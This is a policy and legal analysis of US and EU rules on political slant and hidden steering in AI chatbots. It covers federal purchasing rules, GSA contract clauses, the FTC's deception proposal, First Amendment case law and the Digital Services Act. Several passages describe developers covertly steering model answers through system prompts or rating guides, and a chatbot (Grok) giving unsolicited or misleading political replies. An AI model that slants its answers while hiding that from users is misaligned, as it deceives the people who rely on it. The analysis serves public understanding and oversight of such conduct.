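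Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, has done better in a similar case. It had reported that companies' advertisements on X appeared next to antisemitic posts, and it too received a demand for records from the FTC. *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (Chen and Moore, 2025) explains that a judge blocked the demand in August 2025 after finding that Media Matters was likely to prove retaliation. An appeals panel voted two to one against suspending that order, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. X has the same owner as Grok, so groups that audit xAI's models have particular reason to follow the case.

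NewsGuard has continued to audit chatbots during the dispute. A smaller group might not have been able to produce 41,000 pages or survive losing its customers. The pressure also depends on who funds the auditor. The FTC could pressure NewsGuard through the advertising agencies that buy its ratings, but it has no comparable leverage over the Swedish team, which is funded by Swedish foundations.

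## The United States rule on federal purchases of AI

Since 2025, the US government has tried to make political neutrality a condition of buying AI models. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two Unbiased AI Principles. His budget office wrote instructions for agencies that December, and the government's central purchasing agency spent much of 2026 turning the principles into contract language. By October 2026, the purchasing agency had removed most of the neutrality requirement from its standard clause, although the order remained in force.

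### What the executive order demands

When a user asks for facts or analysis, the first principle, truth-seeking, requires the model to answer truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". It also forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

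The order names only one such dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Its description of DEI in AI includes distorting facts about race or sex, but also incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The two principles could therefore conflict, because psychologists have published much research on unconscious bias, and a model that summarised it accurately would be incorporating the concept.

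The order's three examples of biased AI are all complaints from the right. The first evidently refers to Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers. The principles also apply to a model that leans right, but an official who reads the order learns to look only for a slant to the left.

The ban on intentional judgments is close to a ban on steering because it depends on the developer's intent. An agency could read the requirement that tools be neutral more broadly, to cover unintended slant.

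The exceptions are broad. An employee who asks for a speech in favour of stricter border controls can get one, because the user chose the side. The order also instructed the budget office to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing ideological judgments, for example through the system prompt, the specification or test results. Read literally, this would let a company sell the government a model with a strong political lean as long as the company declared it. But it is unclear who has to see the declaration. The exception refers to the end user, and an employee using a chatbot does not see a document in the purchasing office's files.

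If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the vendor must pay for decommissioning the model. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so an outsider who thinks an agency has bought a slanted model cannot sue under it.

### What agencies request from vendors

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, issued memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but drops the reference to DEI. It requires agencies to request four things from any vendor that wants to sell them a language model. Agencies may request more if they think the planned use calls for it, and OMB suggests that this might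 be the case for chatbots serving the public.

| What the agency requests | Status | What it could reveal about steering |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Required | Almost nothing, since it covers what customers may do |
| Model, system or data cards, which summarise training, risks and test scores | Required | Some slant scores, if the developer chose to include them |
| Tutorials and guides for users | Required | Nothing |
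| A channel for user feedback | Required | Nothing before the purchase |
| System prompt | Optional | Instructions on disputed questions |
| Results and methods of bias tests | Optional | Measured slant on the subjects tested |
| Filters, and training choices that affect accuracy | Optional | Some of the developer's interventions |
| Changes made to satisfy other governments | Optional | Steering that a foreign country or a US state required |

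Large developers already publish most of the required documents for all their customers. A developer could supply all four items without revealing that it was steering opinion through post-training or a system prompt.

The optional requests are much more useful than the required ones. OMB's example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics, but the memorandum sets no pass mark, and the vendor runs the test. Under the memorandum, agencies should also avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

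Many agencies buy through a reseller or get a language model as part of a larger software package. OMB tells agencies to take into account that the developer may then be unwilling to share much. The agency may receive the least information when the most companies have had a chance to alter the model, although the optional tier includes changes made by a vendor other than the developer.

Agencies should state in the contract that these requirements are material, meaning that the vendor's eligibility and payment depend on them. This helps justify ending the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. It may also increase the penalties for lying. NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* reports that contractors could face claims under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

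The requirements apply to every request for bids issued after 11 December 2025. Agencies should add them to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and no later than the point at which they extend a contract. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, including a way for their staff to report answers that violate the principles. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

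The rules exempt national security systems and AI tools that contractors use for their own administration, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules to national security systems where practicable. Agencies need only carry out their own checks on free open-source models. They follow the guidance for image generators where practicable, although the White House's first example of the problem was an image generator.

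### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use. In 2026 it published three versions of a clause on AI. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, copied the two principles almost word for word but left out the exceptions for judgments that a user asked for or could see, so a vendor could not have complied just by disclosing its model's lean.

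GSA issued a revised draft on 17 June. Lawyers have described it as a retreat, and in most respects it was. It covered only language models that process government data, and it replaced a ban on foreign AI with a preference for American systems. But Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that it was stricter on neutrality. It required contractors to ensure that a model followed the principles, whereas in March they only had to make "commercial efforts" to do so. The June draft also listed ways a contractor might introduce ideological content, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and system prompts, which together cover most of the methods of steering.

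| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows both principles | Ensure that it does | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Named ideology | DEI | None | None |
| Government tests | At any time, using undisclosed questions | The same, but GSA must reveal the basis if it acts on the result | The government may still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" |
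| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Contractor pays, with no cap | Contractor pays only if it fails to fix the problem after written notice, up to a cap set for each contract | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The June version was not final. GSA's official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), asked for comments by 3 August before any further action. GSA received more than 75, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which supplies other companies' models through its own software, asked GSA to withdraw the rule completely. A contractors' coalition wrote that its members could not guarantee the neutrality of models they did not control.

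The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told GSA that nobody can guarantee the factual accuracy of a system that works by probability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the think tank that wants developers to publish their specifications, dismissed such complaints. He told NOTUS that the companies "totally understand what the contract means", though he agreed that enforcement needed more study.

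The trade group's objection is only partly convincing. A contract can limit errors without demanding perfection, just as contracts for online services promise 99.9% availability. GSA could have required a model to treat, say, 80% of mirrored political requests alike. Choosing the test is harder, and GSA did not name one. GPT-5.5 did well on Anthropic's paired-prompt test but poorly on the one for covert bias, so the same model could pass or fail depending on which test the contract used.

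Civil-liberties groups objected for other reasons. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other organisations asked GSA to remove the neutrality requirements because they were poorly defined.

GSA largely did so at the end of September. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause no longer bans embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must use reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective when a user asks for facts or analysis. A vendor that took sensible precautions now has a defence if its model unintentionally gives a slanted answer.

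The clause still requires contractors to supply, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", but it no longer lists those principles (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the groups that had objected in August, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. The phrase presumably covers a model that lectures a user who asked for something else, as Grok did about South Africa. It could also cover a sentence about climate change in a summary of flood risks.

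The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its normal purchasing regulations that remains policy until the agency withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule. A formal rule would need another round of public comment, and in October GSA had no date for one. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, says that GSA planned to include the clause in its largest set of government-wide contracts on 6 November.

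The executive order still applies despite the clause, and it directs each agency to put the Unbiased AI Principles into its contracts for language models. An agency that takes the order literally could add the neutrality requirement that GSA removed, so two agencies could buy the same model under different rules.

### Following one complaint

Suppose an employee of the Department of Labor asks the department's chatbot to summarise the evidence on raising the minimum wage. The answer has four paragraphs on lost jobs and one sentence on higher pay. The department bought the chatbot under a new contract containing GSA's final clause and the terms OMB requires.

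The employee must first notice the imbalance and decide to report it, either through the vendor's feedback channel or to the department. If the report goes only to the vendor, the vendor may quietly correct the model or do nothing, and the department may never learn of the complaint.

If the department receives this answer, an official has to decide whether it broke a rule. Even if every sentence in it is true, the official could call it a failure of objectivity, or could conclude that the research covers jobs more than pay. One answer is also weak evidence. The official can run more tests, but has to choose the questions and decide how much imbalance is too much.

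The executive order would allow the answer if the employee had asked for the case against a higher minimum wage, or if the vendor had made the lean readily visible to users. To find out whether the vendor had instructed the model to emphasise lost jobs, the official needs the system prompt. The department already has the prompt if it asked for the optional documents when it bought the chatbot. Otherwise it can ask now, but a reseller that never received the prompt from the developer may have little to provide.

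Under GSA's clause, the department can suspend the chatbot at any time, so an official can remove it from use without first proving that it was slanted.

More likely, the official asks the vendor to fix the problem. The vendor might add a line to the department's system prompt, retrain the model, or argue that the answer was accurate. The executive order requires a reasonable period for correction but does not specify its length, so the official decides how long to wait and whether the new answers are good enough.

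If the vendor refuses to act, the department can terminate the contract for default. The vendor would then owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. Some of the best-known AI contracts are almost free, however. xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency, which would cap those costs at about 10 cents. For such a vendor, the penalties that matter are the loss of government customers and the publicity that would follow.

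The department can also decide at almost any stage to take no further action. A strict official and a lenient one could handle the same complaint in opposite ways and both stay within the rules.

### Enforcement so far

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". The administration had not imposed any by late March 2026, according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026). Merve Hickok works at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that had joined a formal complaint about Grok.

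A coalition of civil society groups complained to OMB that Grok violated the order's demand for neutral and objective AI. They cited the "white genocide" replies and answers that cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The administration nevertheless expanded its use of Grok, including on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform open to more than 3 million military and civilian staff.

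This is a poor record for a rule against slanted AI, but it does not prove that officials ignored a violation. The replies about South Africa came from the public version of Grok on X, and agencies may have bought a version with different instructions. The national-security exemption may cover some military uses. xAI also signed its 18-month contract before OMB issued its memorandum, so the new terms may not have applied. Without a modification, those terms may not apply until the contract comes up for extension around March 2027, nine months before the memorandum expires.

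Hickok calls the memorandum's weak treatment of existing contracts a massive loophole, since the government already had contracts with most leading developers when it appeared. She wants agencies to review all those contracts at once and suspend any vendor that cannot comply. That would be a fairer test of the policy, because federal employees read the answers of the models already in use.

The administration took its best-known action against an AI company in February 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company asked the Pentagon not to use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", but the dispute was about how the military could use the models, not about slanted answers. The order did not depend on these rules, and it showed that the government can drop a vendor without measuring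 any bias.

### What the rule achieves

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* treats OMB's memorandum mainly as a set of disclosure duties. That is fair, because the memorandum specifies which documents a vendor must provide and leaves agencies to decide what a neutral answer looks like. The advantages are that no official has to decide in advance which view of the minimum wage is neutral, and that vendors can meet the requirements in different ways.

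But the memorandum is a weak disclosure rule. Hickok points out that it sets no minimum level of detail for the model cards. xAI initially released Grok 4 without a system card. A later card acknowledged political bias but did not meaningfully explain what the company had done about it, and the card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". An agency could accept either card and still satisfy the minimum requirement.

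Vendors also supply their own test results. OMB's general guidance on buying AI requires independent evaluation, according to Hickok, but the memorandum on language models does not mention such evaluation.

GSA's right to run its own tests could correct this, particularly if it keeps the questions secret. The March draft would have let the government terminate a contract without ever showing the vendor what the model got wrong. The June draft offered a sensible compromise, letting officials keep the questions secret until they used the results against a contractor. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) described this change and the written notice requirement as a meaningful improvement for vendors.

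Hickok is only partly right to criticize the feedback channels for sending complaints to the vendor, which she says has an obvious conflict of interest. OMB also requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report violations. But it requires no such procedure for members of the public who use an agency's chatbot, so the gap is greater for them.

The rule does even less for people who use commercial chatbots. A company can give federal employees a balanced system prompt and give everyone else a different one without breaching its federal contract. GSA's March draft provided for testing the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so the tests would miss an instruction that existed only in the public app.

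A slant that the developer introduced through post-training would probably appear in both versions, and a federal test might detect it. But neither the order nor the memorandum requires agencies to publish what vendors tell them or their own test results. Under the March draft, GSA's test questions, data and methods counted as government data that officials had no duty to disclose. Hickok notes that the public often cannot even find out which version of a model an agency uses.

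Companies may decide that maintaining separate federal and public versions is too much trouble and change the public one as well, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested to NOTUS. Federal purchasing terms would then influence what ordinary users read.

The rule is also poorly suited to steering that serves a developer's own business. A model that exaggerates the cost of regulating AI companies promotes a commercial interest, which an official looking for partisan or ideological judgments might not recognize as either. GSA's March draft would have let the government request documentation of known biases from "commercial, political, or personal considerations", including advertising and endorsements. That provision addressed the problem more directly than the ban on ideological dogmas, but it covered only biases the company already knew about, and the government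 would have received the answers in confidence.

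## The FTC's deception proposal and the First Amendment

The purchasing rules govern the chatbots that federal agencies use, but most Americans use commercial ones. The FTC has authority over those under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in most kinds of business. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposes to treat hidden steering as consumer deception. The agency released it on 1 July after a 2–0 vote, and it appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July (91 Fed. Reg. 41638).

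The FTC's proposal responds to Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order, which mainly targets state AI laws, directed the agency to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models, and when that ban overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's truthful answers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the final policy would advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI, according to the agency's announcement. The proposal therefore has two purposes that are hard to reconcile, protecting chatbot users and weakening state laws.

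### From an advertisement to a violation

The FTC has used the same test for deception since the 1980s. A company breaks the law if something it states, omits or does is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a matter that affects the consumer's choices. The agency need not find anyone who was actually misled, as Free Press (2026), a media-policy group, acknowledges in its comment. Applied to chatbots, the argument has five steps:

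1. AI companies market their models as accurate, or at least as tools that try to give the best answer they can. The FTC quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking".
2. People believe this and rely on the answers. The FTC cites a finding that they accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.
3. A reasonable user therefore expects a model to aim for accuracy, within the limits of the technology, unless the company says otherwise.
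4. A developer breaks that expectation if it deliberately makes the model pursue some other objective and does not tell users.
5. Users would care about the difference when deciding whether to trust the model, so the developer has probably violated section 5.

The fourth step depends on intent. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's analysis, points out that inaccurate answers alone would not be violations. The theory therefore covers steering but not unintended slant. The developer's motive for steering is irrelevant, and the FTC mentions both profit and the shaping of public opinion. The theory would cover a company that slanted its model's answers to head off AI regulation, while it is far from clear that the purchasing rules would. The FTC's examples are narrower. In the main one, a developer trains its model to correct what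 it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

An FTC investigation could also obtain evidence that outside auditors lack, because the agency can compel companies to answer its questions. In September 2025 it ordered seven chatbot companies to report on child safety, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). A developer might, for example, advertise its chatbot as impartial but tell graders in its rating guide to prefer answers that dwell on the costs of AI liability laws. If the FTC obtained the guide, it could compare that instruction with the advertisement instead of measuring slant across thousands of answers. A first offence usually results in an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys.

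The developer could avoid liability by telling users that its model puts certain objectives ahead of what they ask for and expect. The further the model departs from users' expectations, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a notice that appears once and is then left in the fine print. In the example, this might mean a line beside every answer on AI law stating that the chatbot gives extra weight to arguments against liability. Rather than display that line, most companies would drop the instruction or hide it better.

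It is much less clear what an honest developer would have to disclose. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw". It places only one case firmly over that line, a model forced to put a single ideological objective above everything else. The proposal exempts cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the First Amendment does not protect, but it does not define where ordinary safety training ends and ideological steering begins. ZwillGen gives the example of flattery. Users like a model that agrees with them, so a developer that trains its model to correct them overrides what they want for the sake of accuracy. Under the FTC's test, that training could count as either deception or a way of preventing it.

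### The case for the proposal

Consumer law exists partly because buyers cannot inspect every quality of a product. A chatbot user cannot tell whether the rating guide used to train the model favoured one side, just as a shopper cannot tell by looking whether a juice contains the fruit on its label. Competition does not solve the problem, because customers will not leave a company over a slant they cannot see.

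The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank, supports the proposal as an important step. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) cites Pew Research Center surveys showing that about half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Pew also found that people who see an AI summary in their search results click on its sources only 1% of the time. So hardly anyone would discover from the sources that a summary had misled them.

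The proposal would also restrict companies less than a neutrality rule would, because a developer could give its model any political slant as long as it told users about it. Companies that sell speech have never been exempt from ordinary business law. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that the Associated Press, a news agency, had to obey antitrust law just as a seller of food or steel does.

Even opponents of the FTC's proposal accept part of it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation write that ordinary deception law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a technology-policy think tank's submission, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) accept that a chatbot may deceive users if it recommends a product because of a hidden financial interest. The FTC has long taken the same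 view of paid search results.

FDD wants the FTC to go further and treat undisclosed influence by hostile governments as a deceptive omission. China, Russia and Iran publish large amounts of free material, which models are trained on or find through search. FDD cites a 2026 study in *Nature* to support its claim that models describe countries with little press freedom more favourably. Its remedy borrows from the FTC's endorsement rules, which require reviewers to disclose payments. A chatbot would tell users when an answer relied heavily on an adversary's state media, and developers would keep records of their main data sources to support their claims of accuracy.

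Such a label would be easier to defend than a statement about ideology, because whether a government controls a newspaper is usually a matter of fact. It would work for articles that a chatbot finds through search, but a developer often cannot tell which training documents produced an answer. FDD's idea also targets different conduct, because a developer can pass on Russian propaganda without meaning to, and the FTC's theory covers only deliberate choices.

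### Which promises can be checked

Critics mostly attack the first two steps of the argument. Advertisers may make vague boasts, known as puffery, because nobody can prove them false. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by PragerU, a conservative media group, that YouTube had misrepresented its commitment to free expression. The court classed statements such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" as puffery. Szóka and colleagues argue that "truth-seeking" is just as impossible to measure. They also cite a 2004 petition against Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, declined to act because he saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the content of the news.

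The evidence that users expect neutrality is weak. The 90% figure comes from an article about an Anthropic report in which 8.7% of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude. The others may have been busy or lazy, as Szóka and colleagues say, and some may have looked the answer up elsewhere. People can also skip checking an answer without believing that the model has no politics. A survey could show what users believe, but the FTC cites none.

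A 2020 case suggests where a workable line might be. The FTC had sued Agora Financial, which sold a book with a plan for reversing diabetes. The judge refused to rule on the book's medical theory but found that the FTC could challenge two claims in the book's advertising. Agora had said that the plan had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it was entirely about diet. It had also called the plan scientifically proven without any evidence that it had been tested. A court could check both claims without settling a medical dispute.

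By the same reasoning, the FTC would struggle to punish xAI for calling Grok truth-seeking. It would have a much better case against a company that promised never to adjust its model's answers about elections and then did so through its rating guide. A false claim to publish the complete system prompt would be easier still to punish. OpenAI's promise not to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages falls in between, because a court could read the messages but would still have to decide what objectivity means.

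The FTC needs no new policy to enforce specific promises. It has already acted against companies that exaggerated the accuracy of a detector of AI-written text and the abilities of a chatbot "lawyer". But existing law leaves a gap, because a company can protect itself by promising less. The FTC tries to close this gap by treating a promise of accuracy as implied by the nature of the product, so that a company could not withdraw it by editing its website. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that this turns a rule about advertising into a rule about how to build a model. The objection is strong because the FTC's theory relies mainly on the implied promise, which is the part with the least evidence behind it.

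### The claim against Colorado

The FTC names one state law, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, as a cause of hidden steering. It argues that a developer might secretly distort accurate answers to avoid liability under the act for "algorithmic discrimination". Federal law would override, or preempt, the act where the two conflict, because a state cannot require what federal law forbids.

By then Colorado had rewritten the law. xAI challenged the original version in court on 9 April 2026, the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it. The legislature replaced the act in May, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the rules at the centre of the federal complaint were already gone. The FTC maintains that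 the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

The new law covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It excludes systems not intended for such uses, so it would rarely affect a chatbot's answers about an election. Reducing bias does not always make a system less accurate. ZwillGen points to early facial recognition, which worked well on white men and badly on many other people until developers improved the training data.

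The preemption claim also conflicts with the FTC's own account of how companies can avoid deception. Steptoe notes that a company could probably obey both laws by telling users that its model puts compliance with state law ahead of their expectations of accuracy. If that is right, Colorado's law does not require companies to deceive users.

A policy statement could not override the state law in any case. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation describe a similar attempt by the Federal Communications Commission. The agency adopted a policy statement on internet access in 2005 and tried to enforce its principles against Comcast in 2008. An appeals court threw out the agency's order against Comcast in 2010 because Congress had not given it the necessary power. Executive Order 14365 separately calls for draft legislation to preempt state AI laws, which suggests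 that the administration knew Congress would have to act.

Some groups that dislike state AI laws also oppose the FTC's approach. The free-market R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) agrees that state laws are a problem. More than 1,800 AI-related bills are pending, most of them in state legislatures, and a company cannot build fifty versions of a model, so the strictest large state can set the rules for the whole country. But the institute wants Congress to write a national framework and the FTC to deal only with state laws that burden interstate commerce. It warns that looking for ideological distortion in a model's answers would amount to "algorithmic speech policing". The libertarian Cato Institute also sees free-speech problems in state laws and urges the FTC to show restraint. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise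 law group, told the agency that its proposal would violate the First Amendment.

The comment period closed on 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the FTC as processing the responses. The agency appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026. A policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). Even after adopting one, the FTC would have to bring a case against a particular company and persuade a court.

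### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment limits what the government may do to speakers. It does not require a private company to be fair, and it can protect its decision to be unfair. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit by pro-democracy activists who accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of hiding their writings from American users. The judge held that the Constitution protected Baidu's choice of search results as an editorial judgement, even if the accusation was true.

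The most important recent case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had limited large social networks' power to remove or demote posts, largely because state politicians believed the networks were biased against conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a network engages in protected expression when it chooses which posts to show and how to arrange them. Texas wanted to correct the mix of views users saw, but the Court said it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance". The government may use competition law to keep many sources available, but it may not rebalance what one of them publishes.

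The FTC can answer that it would be enforcing a company's promise, not its own idea of balance. Szóka and colleagues reply that the agency cannot police a claim of accuracy without deciding what is accurate. That is true of a broad promise, but not of a promise about what the developer does. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation illustrate the danger with the 2020 presidential election, which the Trump White House has said was stolen. An FTC judging a chatbot's account of that election would be led by the president's appointees. A later commission could use the same power over answers about climate change.

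The FTC has more room to act on advertising, which the First Amendment protects less than other speech. If a chatbot recommends its developer's own products, the answer may count as advertising. An answer about an AI liability bill probably would not, even if the developer stood to gain, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that an economic motive alone does not make speech commercial. Answers that steer opinion on AI policy would therefore probably get more protection than advertising.

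### Whether a model's answer is speech

All of this assumes that a model's answers count as speech, which the Supreme Court has not decided. *Moody* was about posts written by people, whereas a chatbot produces new text that nobody at the company has read. In a separate opinion in that case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it hands content moderation decisions to an AI tool. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. She did let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

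Those who favour First Amendment protection for model output rely on older decisions. In 2011 the Supreme Court gave video games full protection, even though what appears on the screen depends on the player. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation add that people have their own right to receive information, whatever its source. If courts accept this, a rule against certain political answers could be unconstitutional even if neither the model nor its developer counts as a speaker.

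If courts instead ask how much human choice lies behind an answer, deliberate slant could be harder to restrict than accidental slant. A slant that arose by accident in training expresses nobody's view, so it would have the weakest claim to protection, whereas a deliberate instruction to favour one side looks much more like an editorial decision.

### Compelled disclosure and government purchases

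A law that requires a company to disclose facts is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one that changes what its model writes. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose those costs. Under that decision, the government may generally compel a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Courts usually scrutinize other compelled speech much more strictly.

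*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited this exception. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Although the notice was true, the Court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice was about services the state provided and because abortion is a controversial subject.

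Appeals courts have protected other companies from having to describe themselves in contested terms. One ruled in 2015 that manufacturers need not declare that their products had "not been found" free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. Another sided with X in 2024 against a California law that required social networks to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Courts have not settled how far *Zauderer* applies beyond advertising, and the answer affects every proposal to require AI developers to publish information.

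The government has more freedom as a customer. It can choose a model whose answers suit its work, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that Executive Order 14319 may well be lawful for federal purchases. But the government may not use its money to control what a supplier says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal funds to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule governed their speech outside the funded programme. In 1996 it held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing contracts in retaliation for criticising officials. An agency may therefore demand a balanced chatbot for its own staff, but it probably may not require the vendor to give the public version the same politics.

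### Four measures compared

| Measure | What the government would compel | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the existing system prompt | A copy of text the company already uses | The best of the four, though uncertain |
| Publish benchmark scores | The results of a specified test | Fair for technical facts, poor for a disputed measure of bias |
| Declare ideological aims | A description of the company's own beliefs | Poor |
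| Make all public models neutral | Different answers | Very poor |

Publishing a system prompt does not require a company to write anything new or take a position. The instructions may be controversial, but whether the published copy matches the live prompt is a question of fact. For these reasons, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think a mandate may survive a First Amendment challenge. A developer would reply that the prompt is editorial guidance, and that no court would let a state force newspapers to publish their editors' instructions to reporters. It would also argue that *Zauderer* covers what a business tells its customers, not its internal documents.

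Legislators could improve a disclosure law's chances of surviving a First Amendment challenge by requiring every large developer to disclose its whole system prompt, whatever it contains. If the law covered only political instructions, officials would have to decide which instructions were political. A duty to list the political subjects on which raters had received special instructions would raise the same difficulty, although that list would reveal more about steering in post-training than a prompt can.

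Political bias scores are less factual than a car's fuel consumption figures, because researchers do not agree on what political bias is. GPT-5.5, for example, did well on one test and badly on another. A law that made OpenAI publish the worse result as its bias score would force the company to adopt a definition of bias it may reject. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation consider present benchmarks too flawed for a mandate. They would instead use benchmarks to check developers' voluntary claims, so a company that advertised its model as even-handed would need test results to support the claim. This is easier to defend, because the company can always stop making the claim.

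A duty to declare ideological aims would be much harder to defend. Suppose a developer trains its model to say that human activity is warming the climate, which the developer considers accurate and an official considers ideological. A required notice that the model puts ideology ahead of accuracy would make the developer present the official's view as its own. This is the main constitutional weakness of the FTC's proposed disclosure. The agency can reply that a company may avoid the notice by changing its model, but that option gives the government influence over the model's answers, which *Moody* makes hard to justify.

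A requirement that all public models be neutral would almost certainly fail a First Amendment challenge, even if officials used the least political standard and only compared responses to mirrored requests. It would outlaw openly conservative or socialist chatbots even for users who wanted them. Supporters could cite the Fairness Doctrine, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1969 because broadcast frequencies were scarce and the government had to ration them, but launching a chatbot doesn't require a frequency. In 1974 the Court refused to let Florida impose a similar duty on newspapers, despite the argument that a few owners controlled the market.

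## The civic-discourse duty in the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), Europe's main safeguard against steering, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to look for and reduce harm that their services could do to society, including to civic discourse and elections. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, brought ChatGPT under this systemic-risk duty. The duty covers unintended slant as well as steering, but it does not define political neutrality. It also gives auditors a legal right to inspect the company's records, a right that most outside auditors of chatbots lack.

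### A cycle that repeats every year

The Digital Services Act makes the duty a recurring one. It applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them.

| Step | Who acts | What comes out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | The company | A report on the listed risks | By the date the duties start, then at least yearly, and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks |
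| Mitigation (Article 35) | The company | Changes to the service | After it identifies a risk |
| Audit (Article 37) | A firm that the company pays | A verdict: positive, positive with comments, or negative | At least yearly |
| Data access (Article 40) | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Independent studies | On request |
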